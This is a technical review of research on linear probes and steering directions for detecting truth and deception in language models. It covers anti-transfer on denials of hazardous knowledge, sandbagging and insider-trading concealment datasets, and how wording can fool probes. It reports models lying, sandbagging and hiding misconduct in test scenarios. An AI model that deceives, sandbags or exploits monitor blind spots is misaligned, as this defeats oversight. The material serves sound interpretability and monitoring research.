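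The five shared directions may be fragments of a single shift, since INLP can split one shift across many rounds. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is poor at erasure and use it only to produce orthogonal directions that predict well. The domain-specific directions are harder to explain as fragments, because what remained of a shared shift would probably still work in more than one domain. But they could be accidents of how each dataset was written, like the city feature that Bürger and colleagues found outside their plane.

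A second experiment looked for partly shared directions. The researchers used LEACE to erase one kind of truth and then retrained probes for the others. Each new probe still classified its own kind perfectly, but it transferred well to some kinds and failed on others. The failures varied with the kind of truth erased. This is better evidence for partial overlap than the INLP directions are, because a single direction shared equally by all the kinds of truth would not produce these mixed results.

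They also tried to estimate how much of the signal each group of domains shares. They treated the amount by which a probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 as the sum of contributions from different subspaces, and looked for a small set of subspaces that would reproduce the results. The solution gave most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. But AUROCs aren't additive, since they level off near 1. The model also doesn't allow negative contributions, so it can't represent a direction that changes sign. The estimate therefore illustrates their hypothesis but doesn't test it against a sign-changing axis.

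### Steering with shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added each direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

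The domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. On questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the domain-specific directions raised it by 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by 0.11. Neither had much effect where the model favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

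The researchers suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which would make it useful for monitoring but not for steering. That may be right, but the test favours the specific directions because its questions are factual, as were most of the datasets that produced those directions. The general direction also had to account for sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. The effects are small, and none of the questions gives the model a reason to lie, so the experiment is weak evidence about steering deception.

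### The effect of chat training

Sycophantic lies were closer to ordinary falsehoods in base models, which have had no chat training, than in chat models. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, compared with 0.62 in the chat version of 70B and 0.59 in that of 8B. Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly.

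Ying and colleagues propose that chat training moves the representation of sycophancy away from that of other lies, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison establishes only a correlation. There is also a simpler explanation if the base models processed answers written by chat models. In that case, a base model was processing another model's wrong answer, whereas the chat model was producing its own answer to please a user.

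### Denials of hazardous knowledge

Some lies score far below 0.5, which partial overlap alone doesn't explain. The best-known case comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four Liars' Bench datasets. In "convincing game", the model must persuade the user of something false about itself. In "gender secret", a fine-tuned model hides that it knows the user's gender. In the other two, the model is in a harmful context, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and either picks an answer it believes to be wrong ("harm choice") or denies knowing an answer it knows ("harm denial").

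The probes learned from 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, along with examples like those used in the original benchmark. Each cell below gives the AUROC in Mistral Small 3.1 at 20% and then 66% of the way through the network:

| Probe | Harm denial | Harm choice | Gender secret | Convincing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.84 |
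| Truth and polarity plane | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| INLP | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Difference in means | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.44 |
| Quadratic classifier | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Follow-up question | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

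The plane and INLP gave almost the same results as logistic regression. This is evidence that more elaborate probes don't fix poor transfer, but it isn't evidence about how many directions there are, because a linear classifier in a plane still scores activations on one direction, and so does an INLP detector if it adds up its scores. The quadratic classifier could have used a more complicated structure, but it did worse than logistic regression on average, perhaps because it overfitted the training examples.

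Moustafa and colleagues interpret the scores near 0.13 as active anti-transfer, in which the direction for direct fabrication is inverted when a model denies hazardous knowledge. They also say that the gap between their training and test data probably contributed. The inversion is much weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where logistic regression scored 0.35 on the same kind of denial and the quadratic classifier scored 0.54. Even within Mistral, the harm-choice score fell from 0.64 at the shallower layer to 0.31 at the deeper one.

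The type of lie in the training data also mattered. Logistic regression did best on harm denial when its added examples were all omissions, and the full mixture of lie types was never the best training set. Ying and colleagues got good results by training on all their domains, but they tested on those same domains, and varied training data doesn't guarantee transfer to a new domain.

### What the wording of a denial explains

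Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, looked at the wording of the harm denials. Llama 3.3 70B claimed not to know the answer in 125 of the 139 lies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that did nothing but score denials *lower* than other replies would have an AUROC of 0.084.

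That could easily happen with a probe trained on fabrications, where the lies are confident assertions and "I don't know" sounds honest. The scores near 0.13 may therefore reflect the phrase more than the lie. The wording might also account for much of the 0.94 to 0.95 that Moustafa and colleagues got from a probe trained on the denials, though the 0.916 comes from a different model.

The result also depends on the layer. A standard probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.12 on the denials at layer 20 of Llama, but a probe trained the same way ranked them well at the middle layer. If the model represented these lies in an opposite way, we would still need to explain why the opposition is absent at the middle layer.

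Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from role-play by averaging activations over several deceptive personas and subtracting the average over honest ones. The original version, from an earlier study, scored 0.148 on the denials at layer 20. Adding characters who deny knowledge they have, along with honest counterparts, raised the score, but apparently by making the direction respond to claims of ignorance in general. A direction built from only the new characters flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false.

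To remove the effect of wording, the researchers kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, the persona directions at the middle layer did not exceed the range covered by 95% of random directions. The main persona directions also did not exceed that range in Qwen and only reached its edge in Gemma, but one clearly exceeded it in Mistral.

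The researchers had more success with a direction for knowledge. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers placed the same denials after every question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. The two sets differ in style, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time, so this direction might partly reflect the kind of question. With more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and the new direction still passed all 11 tests the researchers had fixed in advance.

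A harm denial is a lie if the reply denies knowledge that the model has. Honest denials and honest claims to know each have only one of these two properties, denial and knowledge, so adding a score for each property can pick out the lies. This structure differs from a general lying direction that changes sign. It also explains how a probe that has learned only one of the properties can fail badly.

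### Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers

Transfer looks much better in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, an "honest" version on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. Probes trained to separate the two versions' activations on TruthfulQA also separated them on MMLU questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in four of the models and 0.913 in the smallest.

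However, the label "dishonest" also identifies which fine-tuned model produced the activation. To check whether this matters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1. Fine-tuning evidently changes activations enough to explain the near-perfect transfer.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak reassurance, because the difference between two fine-tuned models depends on how they were trained, and another pair may well differ along another direction. A better test would be to fine-tune several pairs of honest and dishonest models and check whether a probe trained on one pair works on the others.

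When Zolfaghari paraphrased the original TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface phrasing. But MMLU questions differ from TruthfulQA questions far more than paraphrases do, and the probes classified answers to those almost perfectly. Zolfaghari mentions that the fine-tuned versions in the paraphrase experiment may have had different settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe was trained on the original versions and tested on activations from new ones, differences between the versions would explain the drop better than the paraphrasing does.

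Steering with the direction was inconclusive because settings strong enough to have any measurable effect often produced repetitive nonsense. Zolfaghari does not claim that the fine-tuned models know the right answers or intend to deceive. The study therefore offers little support for a dishonesty direction shared across domains and no support for a shared direction of strategic deception.

### Overlap, reversal or artefact

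A shared direction combined with more specific ones best fits the evidence on the truth of statements. It explains why probes transfer between kinds of truth, why erasing one kind damages only some transfers, and why some signal remains within a single topic after the general direction is removed. Some of the specific directions are probably dataset artefacts, but artefacts alone wouldn't make a direction learned from English sentences about cities work on German sentences about animals.

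There is less evidence for lies, though some of it supports the same conclusion. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The two mean shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 for random directions. If each shift consists of the same shared part plus an unrelated specific part, a cosine of 0.52 means the shared part makes up 52% of each shift's squared length.

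Probes trained on the spontaneous lies detected the instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while probes trained on the instructed lies detected the spontaneous ones with an AUROC of at most 0.918. Luikham tested only one model. Every prompt stated the true fact that the model was supposed to reveal or hide, so the shared part may represent a reply that conflicts with the prompt or leaves something out.

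Al Zami and colleagues test this more directly by training on several kinds of lie and testing on another. Once they set the harm denials aside, a probe trained on all the other datasets together scored about 0.92 in Llama. This is the best evidence here for a direction shared between kinds of lie, because success on the training datasets can't explain it. However, it comes from one model and a handful of datasets, and it leaves out the harm denials, where a monitor would be most misleading.

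Probes trained on a single kind of lie do much worse on other kinds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind used for training and 0.67 on new kinds. Performance on new kinds held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while performance on the original kind kept improving. The extra examples probably led the probes to rely more on features specific to their dataset. The poor transfer could come from real differences between kinds of lie or from differences in wording, and these results don't show which.

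A single axis whose sign changes is well supported only for negation in the early layers. For lies, the direction of the reversal varies with depth and with the model, as in Mistral's harm-choice scores and the weaker inversion in Gemma. The negation results show that a real representation could behave this way, but the wording of the replies and the choice of labels may more simply explain the results for harm denials and expectation-inverted statements. Before attributing a score of 0.13 to the geometry of lying, one should check whether a classifier given only the text would score 0.87 or more.

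None of these results isolates an intention to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. It gives the example of a program that tosses two coins, one for whether it will trade on insider information and one for whether it will admit this. Some of its outputs describe a deceptive plan, but the program has no aim. The identically worded denials come closest to a suitable test because the statement stays fixed while the model's knowledge varies. But a model that knows the answer might still say "I do not know" because it was trained to refuse hazardous questions in those words, without aiming to give the user a false belief.

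## Choosing principal components that transfer to new deception

A probe trained on one kind of lie usually does much worse on another, but the same training data might still contain a better direction than the one the probe learns. Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper. They kept the training examples fixed and changed which principal components the probe could use. With the right components, the probe did almost as well on one new dataset as a probe trained on that dataset.

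### From role-play to insider trading and sandbagging

The experiments use replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four settings. GPT-4o labelled each reply as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones. This removed 38% of the role-play replies and left only 59 honest ones for training.

| Dataset | Setting | Honest / deceptive replies | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
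|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (source) | A simple scenario gives the model an opportunity to lie | 59 / 172 | – | – |
| Insider trading report | The model, acting as a trader, decides whether to honestly report that it used insider information | 194 / 61 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading confirmation | The model has hidden its use of insider information and is asked to confirm that it used none | 38 / 84 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
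| Sandbagging | The prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others | 375 / 246 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Average the layer-15 activations over the tokens of each reply.
2. Rescale every entry to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the role-play replies, and apply the same rescaling to the other datasets.
3. Run PCA on the role-play activations and keep the first 100 components.
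4. Choose some of these components and compute each reply's scores on them.
5. Fit a penalised logistic regression to the role-play labels, and test it on another dataset.

They chose layer 15 because Ying and colleagues had found that transfer between kinds of truth was best there. Like Kumar, they ran PCA on the activations rather than on paired differences. The method is therefore not LAT, and the components can reflect anything that varies between role-play replies.

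The probes in the fourth column of the table use the full activation. Those in the last column use only the 100 role-play components, with weights fitted to each new dataset, and they do well on all three. The components therefore contain enough information to detect each kind of deception, and the low scores come from the direction learned from the role-play data.

The full probe is also a probe on principal components. After centring, the 231 training replies have at most 230 components, and the weights of a penalised logistic regression are always a combination of them. Choosing 15 components forces the weights on the others to zero.

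### A search that uses the answers

To find out how well a role-play probe could transfer, Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search. They started with no components and tried adding each of the 100 principal components in turn. For each one, they fitted a probe to the role-play labels and measured its AUROC on the new dataset. They kept the component that raised the AUROC most and repeated the process until no addition raised it by more than 0.001.

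The search stopped after an average of 15 components for the insider trading reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Both final scores are close to those of probes trained on the same datasets.

Yoo and Skapars treat these figures as an upper bound because the search uses labels from the dataset it is trying to predict. They chose the components on four fifths of each dataset and measured the AUROC on the remaining fifth, so the search couldn't simply memorise the test replies. But it could still adapt to the dataset, and someone monitoring for an unfamiliar kind of deception would have no such labels. (It isn't a strict upper bound either, since a greedy search can miss the best combination.)

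This adaptation can raise a probe's AUROC substantially, even if role-play has nothing in common with the new dataset. Suppose 30 of the 100 components each separate honest from deceptive replies in the new dataset by 0.4 standard deviations, and they vary independently. A probe that gives these 30 components weights of equal size, all with the right sign, would have an AUROC of 0.94. If a role-play probe also gives them weights of equal size but has the right sign on only 15, as expected by chance, its AUROC is 0.5. A search that keeps only those 15 components raises the AUROC to 0.86.

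That is higher than the greedy result for sandbagging but lower than the 0.929 for reports, where the role-play probe already did better than chance before any selection. One could measure this effect by shuffling the role-play labels and repeating the search. If the AUROC on sandbagging still rose to about 0.8, the original result would be very weak evidence that role-play and sandbagging have something in common. Yoo and Skapars don't report this control.

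The search doesn't seem to have found one deception subspace shared across the datasets. When Yoo and Skapars ran it on each full dataset, the sets for reports and confirmations had no components in common, although both datasets concern a trader hiding insider information. Reports and sandbagging shared three components, and confirmations and sandbagging shared two. That makes five in total, and random sets of the same sizes would share about four. The small overlap doesn't prove that the datasets rely on different representations, because many different sets may work about equally well.

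### Why variance and probe weights are poor guides

Without labels from the new dataset, the simplest rule is to keep the components with the most variance. Yoo and Skapars tried this with the same number of components as the greedy search. It matched the search on confirmations, where the full probe already did well, but did much worse on reports and sandbagging. None of the five highest-variance components appears in any of the three greedy sets.

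Ying and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 3.3 70B, where true and false statements were mixed together along the directions of highest variance.

Another option is to keep the components that matter most to the role-play probe. Yoo and Skapars measured how much each component moves the probe's score by multiplying the size of the probe's weight on it by the component's standard deviation, and ranked the components by the result. A new probe trained on the top components transferred about as well as the full probe, so this ranking mostly kept the features that had caused the poor transfer.

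The penalty on weights may be part of the reason. A low-variance component needs a larger weight than a high-variance one to change the score by the same amount, so it incurs a larger penalty. Ten of the top 15 components in the role-play ranking are among the first 12 by variance. Rescaling all the components to equal variance before fitting the probe would show whether the penalty is responsible.

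Yoo and Skapars also ranked components by their importance to a probe trained on the new dataset, then fitted the final weights to role-play as before. This worked well on reports, but it was worse than the greedy search on confirmations and below chance on sandbagging. The most informative components can do badly because the ranking uses only the size of each weight, and a component can strongly separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but in opposite directions. In the example with 30 components, this ranking would keep all of them, including the 15 with the wrong sign, so the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

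### Asking a language model which components will transfer

The study's most useful result comes from a way of choosing components that needs no labels from the new datasets. For each of the 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars instructed it to give low ratings to components that tracked surface cues or task-specific phrasing.

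No component received a rating above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components rated 6 both times. A probe on these components, with weights fitted to role-play, had an AUROC of 0.881 on reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. It closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy result on reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. The comparison is uninformative on confirmations because the full probe left too little room for improvement.

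The gain on reports is large, but the gain on sandbagging, from 0.606 to 0.662, is less certain because the limited number of test replies alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.02.

The descriptions may explain why reports benefited more. GPT-5-mini described component 62 as denying or deflecting versus giving details, component 57 as denying or minimising versus giving incriminating details, and component 86 as hedging and defensive wording. A trader who hides insider information is likely to do some of these things, but a model that deliberately answers a question wrongly doesn't have to. The selected components may therefore track denial and evasion, which would help only with lies that take that form. GPT-5-mini also noted that honest speakers deny things too.

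Its ratings were also inconsistent. It described components 4, 7 and 8 in almost the same terms, as a contrast between denying and admitting something, but rated them 6, 3 and 4. Some of the differences may reflect how much each component depended on an explicit "yes" or "no", but it is hard to see a clear boundary between the components that were kept and the rest.

An earlier attempt to remove misleading features in this way had smaller benefits. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For each of three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by relevance, based on written descriptions. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the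 third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

They also found that a feature can be relevant and still fail to transfer. One that responded to the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. Similarly, a component that tracks deception in role-play might not track it in sandbagging, and a description based only on role-play examples would not reveal this.

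### A restraint on overfitting

Yoo and Skapars conclude that how well a probe transfers depends largely on the choice of subspace, which seems right within their experiments. It doesn't follow that deception occupies the chosen subspace. A linear probe on 15 or 19 components still scores activations along a single direction, and the subspace limits the directions available in training.

A limit like this can help even if only one component is related to deception. Suppose that in the role-play data, a general deception component separates the groups by one standard deviation and an unrelated surface feature separates them by two. If the two vary independently, the best probe gives the surface feature twice as much weight. In a new dataset, the general component still separates the groups equally well, but the surface feature carries no information.

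| Components available | AUROC on role-play | AUROC on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| General component only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Removing the surface feature makes the probe worse on its own dataset and better on the new one. Adding a dozen irrelevant components would barely change these results, as long as the probe gave them little weight. The result would look like a 13-dimensional subspace that transfers well, but only one of its dimensions would be about deception.

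Using fewer components also reduces overfitting to noise. With all 230 components and no penalty, a probe could perfectly fit almost any labelling of the 231 role-play replies, but with 15 it could fit only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings.

The controls don't show how much of the benefit comes from using fewer components and how much from using the right ones. The 19 chosen components did better than the other 81, but the probe on those 81 had far more weights to fit. The chosen components also did much better on reports and sandbagging than the 19 components with the most variance. That comparison holds the number of components fixed, but the role-play probe's misleading features seem to be concentrated among the high-variance components, which makes them a weak baseline. Random sets of 19 components would be a fairer comparison. If most of them also scored well above 0.706 on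 reports, the language model's choices would matter less than they seem to.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restricted probes further, working mainly with Llama 3.2 3B. They had the model answer questions in its default persona, as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each persona and ran PCA on the averages. They then trained probes on other deception datasets, using only the first three components as inputs. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

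Mahadik and Skapars also show improvements for the first component alone, with the largest gains on pairs where the full probe had transferred poorly. A linear probe on one component can learn only a sign and a threshold, so these gains come from a direction the personas had already fixed, not from combining several deception directions. They included random subspaces and PCA on the training datasets as controls, but their main conclusions concern the improvement over full activations.

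### Replication and a causal test

Yoo and Skapars used one model, one layer and one training dataset, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to others. Obvious extensions would be to train on sandbagging and test on role-play, and to repeat the selection with different role-play replies, since 59 honest examples are few.

A more direct test of a shared subspace would be to choose components using one new dataset and measure transfer to another. For example, one could take the components that the greedy search chose for insider trading reports, fit a probe's weights to role-play and test it on sandbagging. If it did much better than probes on equally large random sets of components, the chosen components would have to reflect something the datasets share.

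Even then, the components might only be correlated with deception. Yoo and Skapars say they did not remove the components while the model was running. One could remove the 19 components as the model writes its insider trading report and count how often it admits to using the tip. Removing 19 other components with similar variance would show how much of any change came from general disruption. The steering test by Ying and colleagues at the same layer of the same model showed that good detection does not guarantee an effect.

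## Whether several directions control truthful and deceptive output

A direction can separate lies from honest replies even if the model's later layers never use it. The model might write the same information to several places in the residual stream and read only one of them, or the direction might track something that merely accompanies lying. To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers have to change the activations and observe the result. They can add the direction, remove it or restore it after removal, and each intervention tests something different.

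### What adding, removing and restoring show

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test restoration. The researchers record the activation's score on a direction at one token, remove the direction at every token, and then add the recorded score times the direction back at every token. If $G$ measures the behaviour, the recovery is

$$\frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{removed}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{removed}}}$$

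A recovery of 1 means that restoring the score undid all the damage. The test is informative because a single token's score replaces the scores at all the other tokens. Restoring each token's own score would nearly recreate the original activations, so a high recovery would mean little.

Adding a direction to a model's activations can show that later layers respond to it, but not that the model uses it in ordinary operation. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for lies and 0 for honest replies, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is always 0 in ordinary use, but raising it would make the model lie. The direction (1, 1)/√2 then detects lies perfectly because it includes the first entry, and adding it makes the model lie because it raises the second. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2024 and called the route through the second entry a dormant pathway.

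Removal has a different weakness. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates it with an activation $(y, y)$ that holds two copies of the same information. If a probe uses the first copy, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy just as well. The removal makes the model fail if later layers read the first copy and has no effect if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model depends on the information, because the second copy remains.

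Jiang found this in small networks trained to track things such as parity or the nesting of brackets. In one of them, a probe was 98.7% accurate before its direction was removed, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. Removing a whole subspace found by INLP had much larger effects. Two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy on parity, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

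Parity may occupy fewer than the 256 directions that Jiang removed from each language model, since INLP can need many rounds to remove a single mean shift. In the example with two copies, removing the single direction (1, 1)/√2 deletes both copies.

### Detecting lies and causing them

Deception directions sometimes fail to steer output at all. *Rift* (2026) reports that the average difference between lying and honest activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding this difference to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from a lying model's activations restored the truth in none of eight cases. With only eight cases, a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail on all of them about 6% of the time. The result also comes from one small model, which may not be very good at lying on purpose.

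Effects on factual accuracy are clearer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, added a probe's direction for correct answers to the activations of Qwen2-7B. The model's error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56% to 52% with the direction added and rose to 61% with it subtracted. A random direction changed it by only 0.8 points. However, a wrong answer is not necessarily a lie, and the effect is modest for a direction that detects correctness with an AUROC of 0.94.

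Luikham steered lies themselves in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the best place to detect them was not the best place to find a steering vector. For spontaneous lies, a probe had an AUROC of 0.981 on the reply but only 0.604 on the last token of the prompt. The best steering vectors nevertheless came from that last prompt token. Luikham computed a mean shift there for each setting and each kind of lie, and added or subtracted it at layers 19 to 32. GPT-4.1 Mini then rated each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication or omission:

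| Prompts and kind of lie | Unsteered | Instructed direction subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 / 0.0 | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 / 1.1 | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

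In the last two rows, Luikham subtracted directions when the prompt asked for deception and added them when it asked for honesty, so there are two unsteered scores.

Directions from the instructed setting changed the amount of lying in the spontaneous setting, and vice versa. Yet at the last prompt token in layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Nearly orthogonal directions therefore control the same kind of lie, as one would expect if deception had several dimensions.

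In scenarios where the unsteered model fabricated, subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of the replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. These percentages match 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios. Random control directions of the same size made 35% honest on average, so a good part of the change can come from any disturbance or from generating the reply again. At strengths above 1.0, the replies became less coherent.

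### Concept cones for true and false statements

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not those directions affect the output. One can instead search for directions that change the output. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, did this for true and false statements, adapting a method from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025).

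A concept cone is the set of weighted sums of some orthogonal directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive:

$$\Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i v_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Two orthogonal directions span a plane, but their cone is only the quarter of that plane where both weights are nonnegative. Leaving out negative weights makes sense for steering because a full subspace couldn't have one consistent effect. If adding $v_1$ makes a model call more statements true, subtracting it should do the opposite.

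Yu and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and blocked every other answer. They then used gradient descent to find directions that minimise

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{remove}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{retain}}$$

where the $\lambda$s here are fixed weights for the three terms:

- $L_{\text{add}}$ is low if adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
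- $L_{\text{remove}}$ is low if removing the direction makes the model answer "No" to true statements.
- $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the intervention barely changes the model's predicted tokens when it follows general instructions.

They trained cones with one to five dimensions in three Qwen 2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models. To test a cone, they drew 64 random directions from inside it and removed each one from the activations at every layer and token. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong:

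| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| Four | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| Five | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

In Yu and colleagues' figures, no larger cone did better than a single direction in any model, so the figures don't support their claim that adding dimensions generally improves control. One direction already switched nearly every answer, which left almost no room for improvement. The larger models do contain five orthogonal directions that each switch answers, as do the combinations in between, but this doesn't show that any of the extra directions are needed.

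It is also doubtful that these directions represent truth. Each is trained to turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. A direction for agreeing with the user's statement would do both without representing truth. The researchers got similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, and models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" when free to choose their words. This rules out a direction for one particular word, but not a direction for agreement. A better test would include questions whose correct answer is "No" when the statement is true.

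The side effects were small. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the intervention changes the model's predictions, was between 0.026 and 0.045 on 200 general instructions. But the training had penalised this kind of change, and the researchers discarded any cone with a basis direction whose divergence was above 0.1. They also chose instructions unlikely to raise factual disputes, so the test gives little evidence about harm to other factual answers. They found no working cone for sentiment or toxicity.

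Yu and colleagues also compared the basis directions with the difference in means in Gemma 9B. The first basis direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and the others had similarities below 0.00000001. They conclude that the difference in means captures just one facet of truth. However, unrelated directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Values a million times smaller almost certainly come from how the algorithm built the basis, and are not evidence about the model.

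PCA can return a direction along which activations vary a lot but which no later layer uses, whereas this kind of optimisation can return one that affects later layers but along which activations hardly vary in ordinary text, like the dormant second entry in the earlier example. One could check for such dormant directions by measuring how much the model's own activations on true and false statements differ along each basis direction.

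### Splitting a deception probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked inside a single probe direction. They split it into features from the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the score of an activation $h$ on a probe $w$ is roughly

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

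The probe was the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, refitted at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B while the model was prompted to answer factual questions deceptively. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The first used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely the feature aligns with the probe. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

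They then removed groups of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from malformed output. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped about twice as many answers as removing those most aligned with the probe, but changed the probe's score much less. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, where removing the features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

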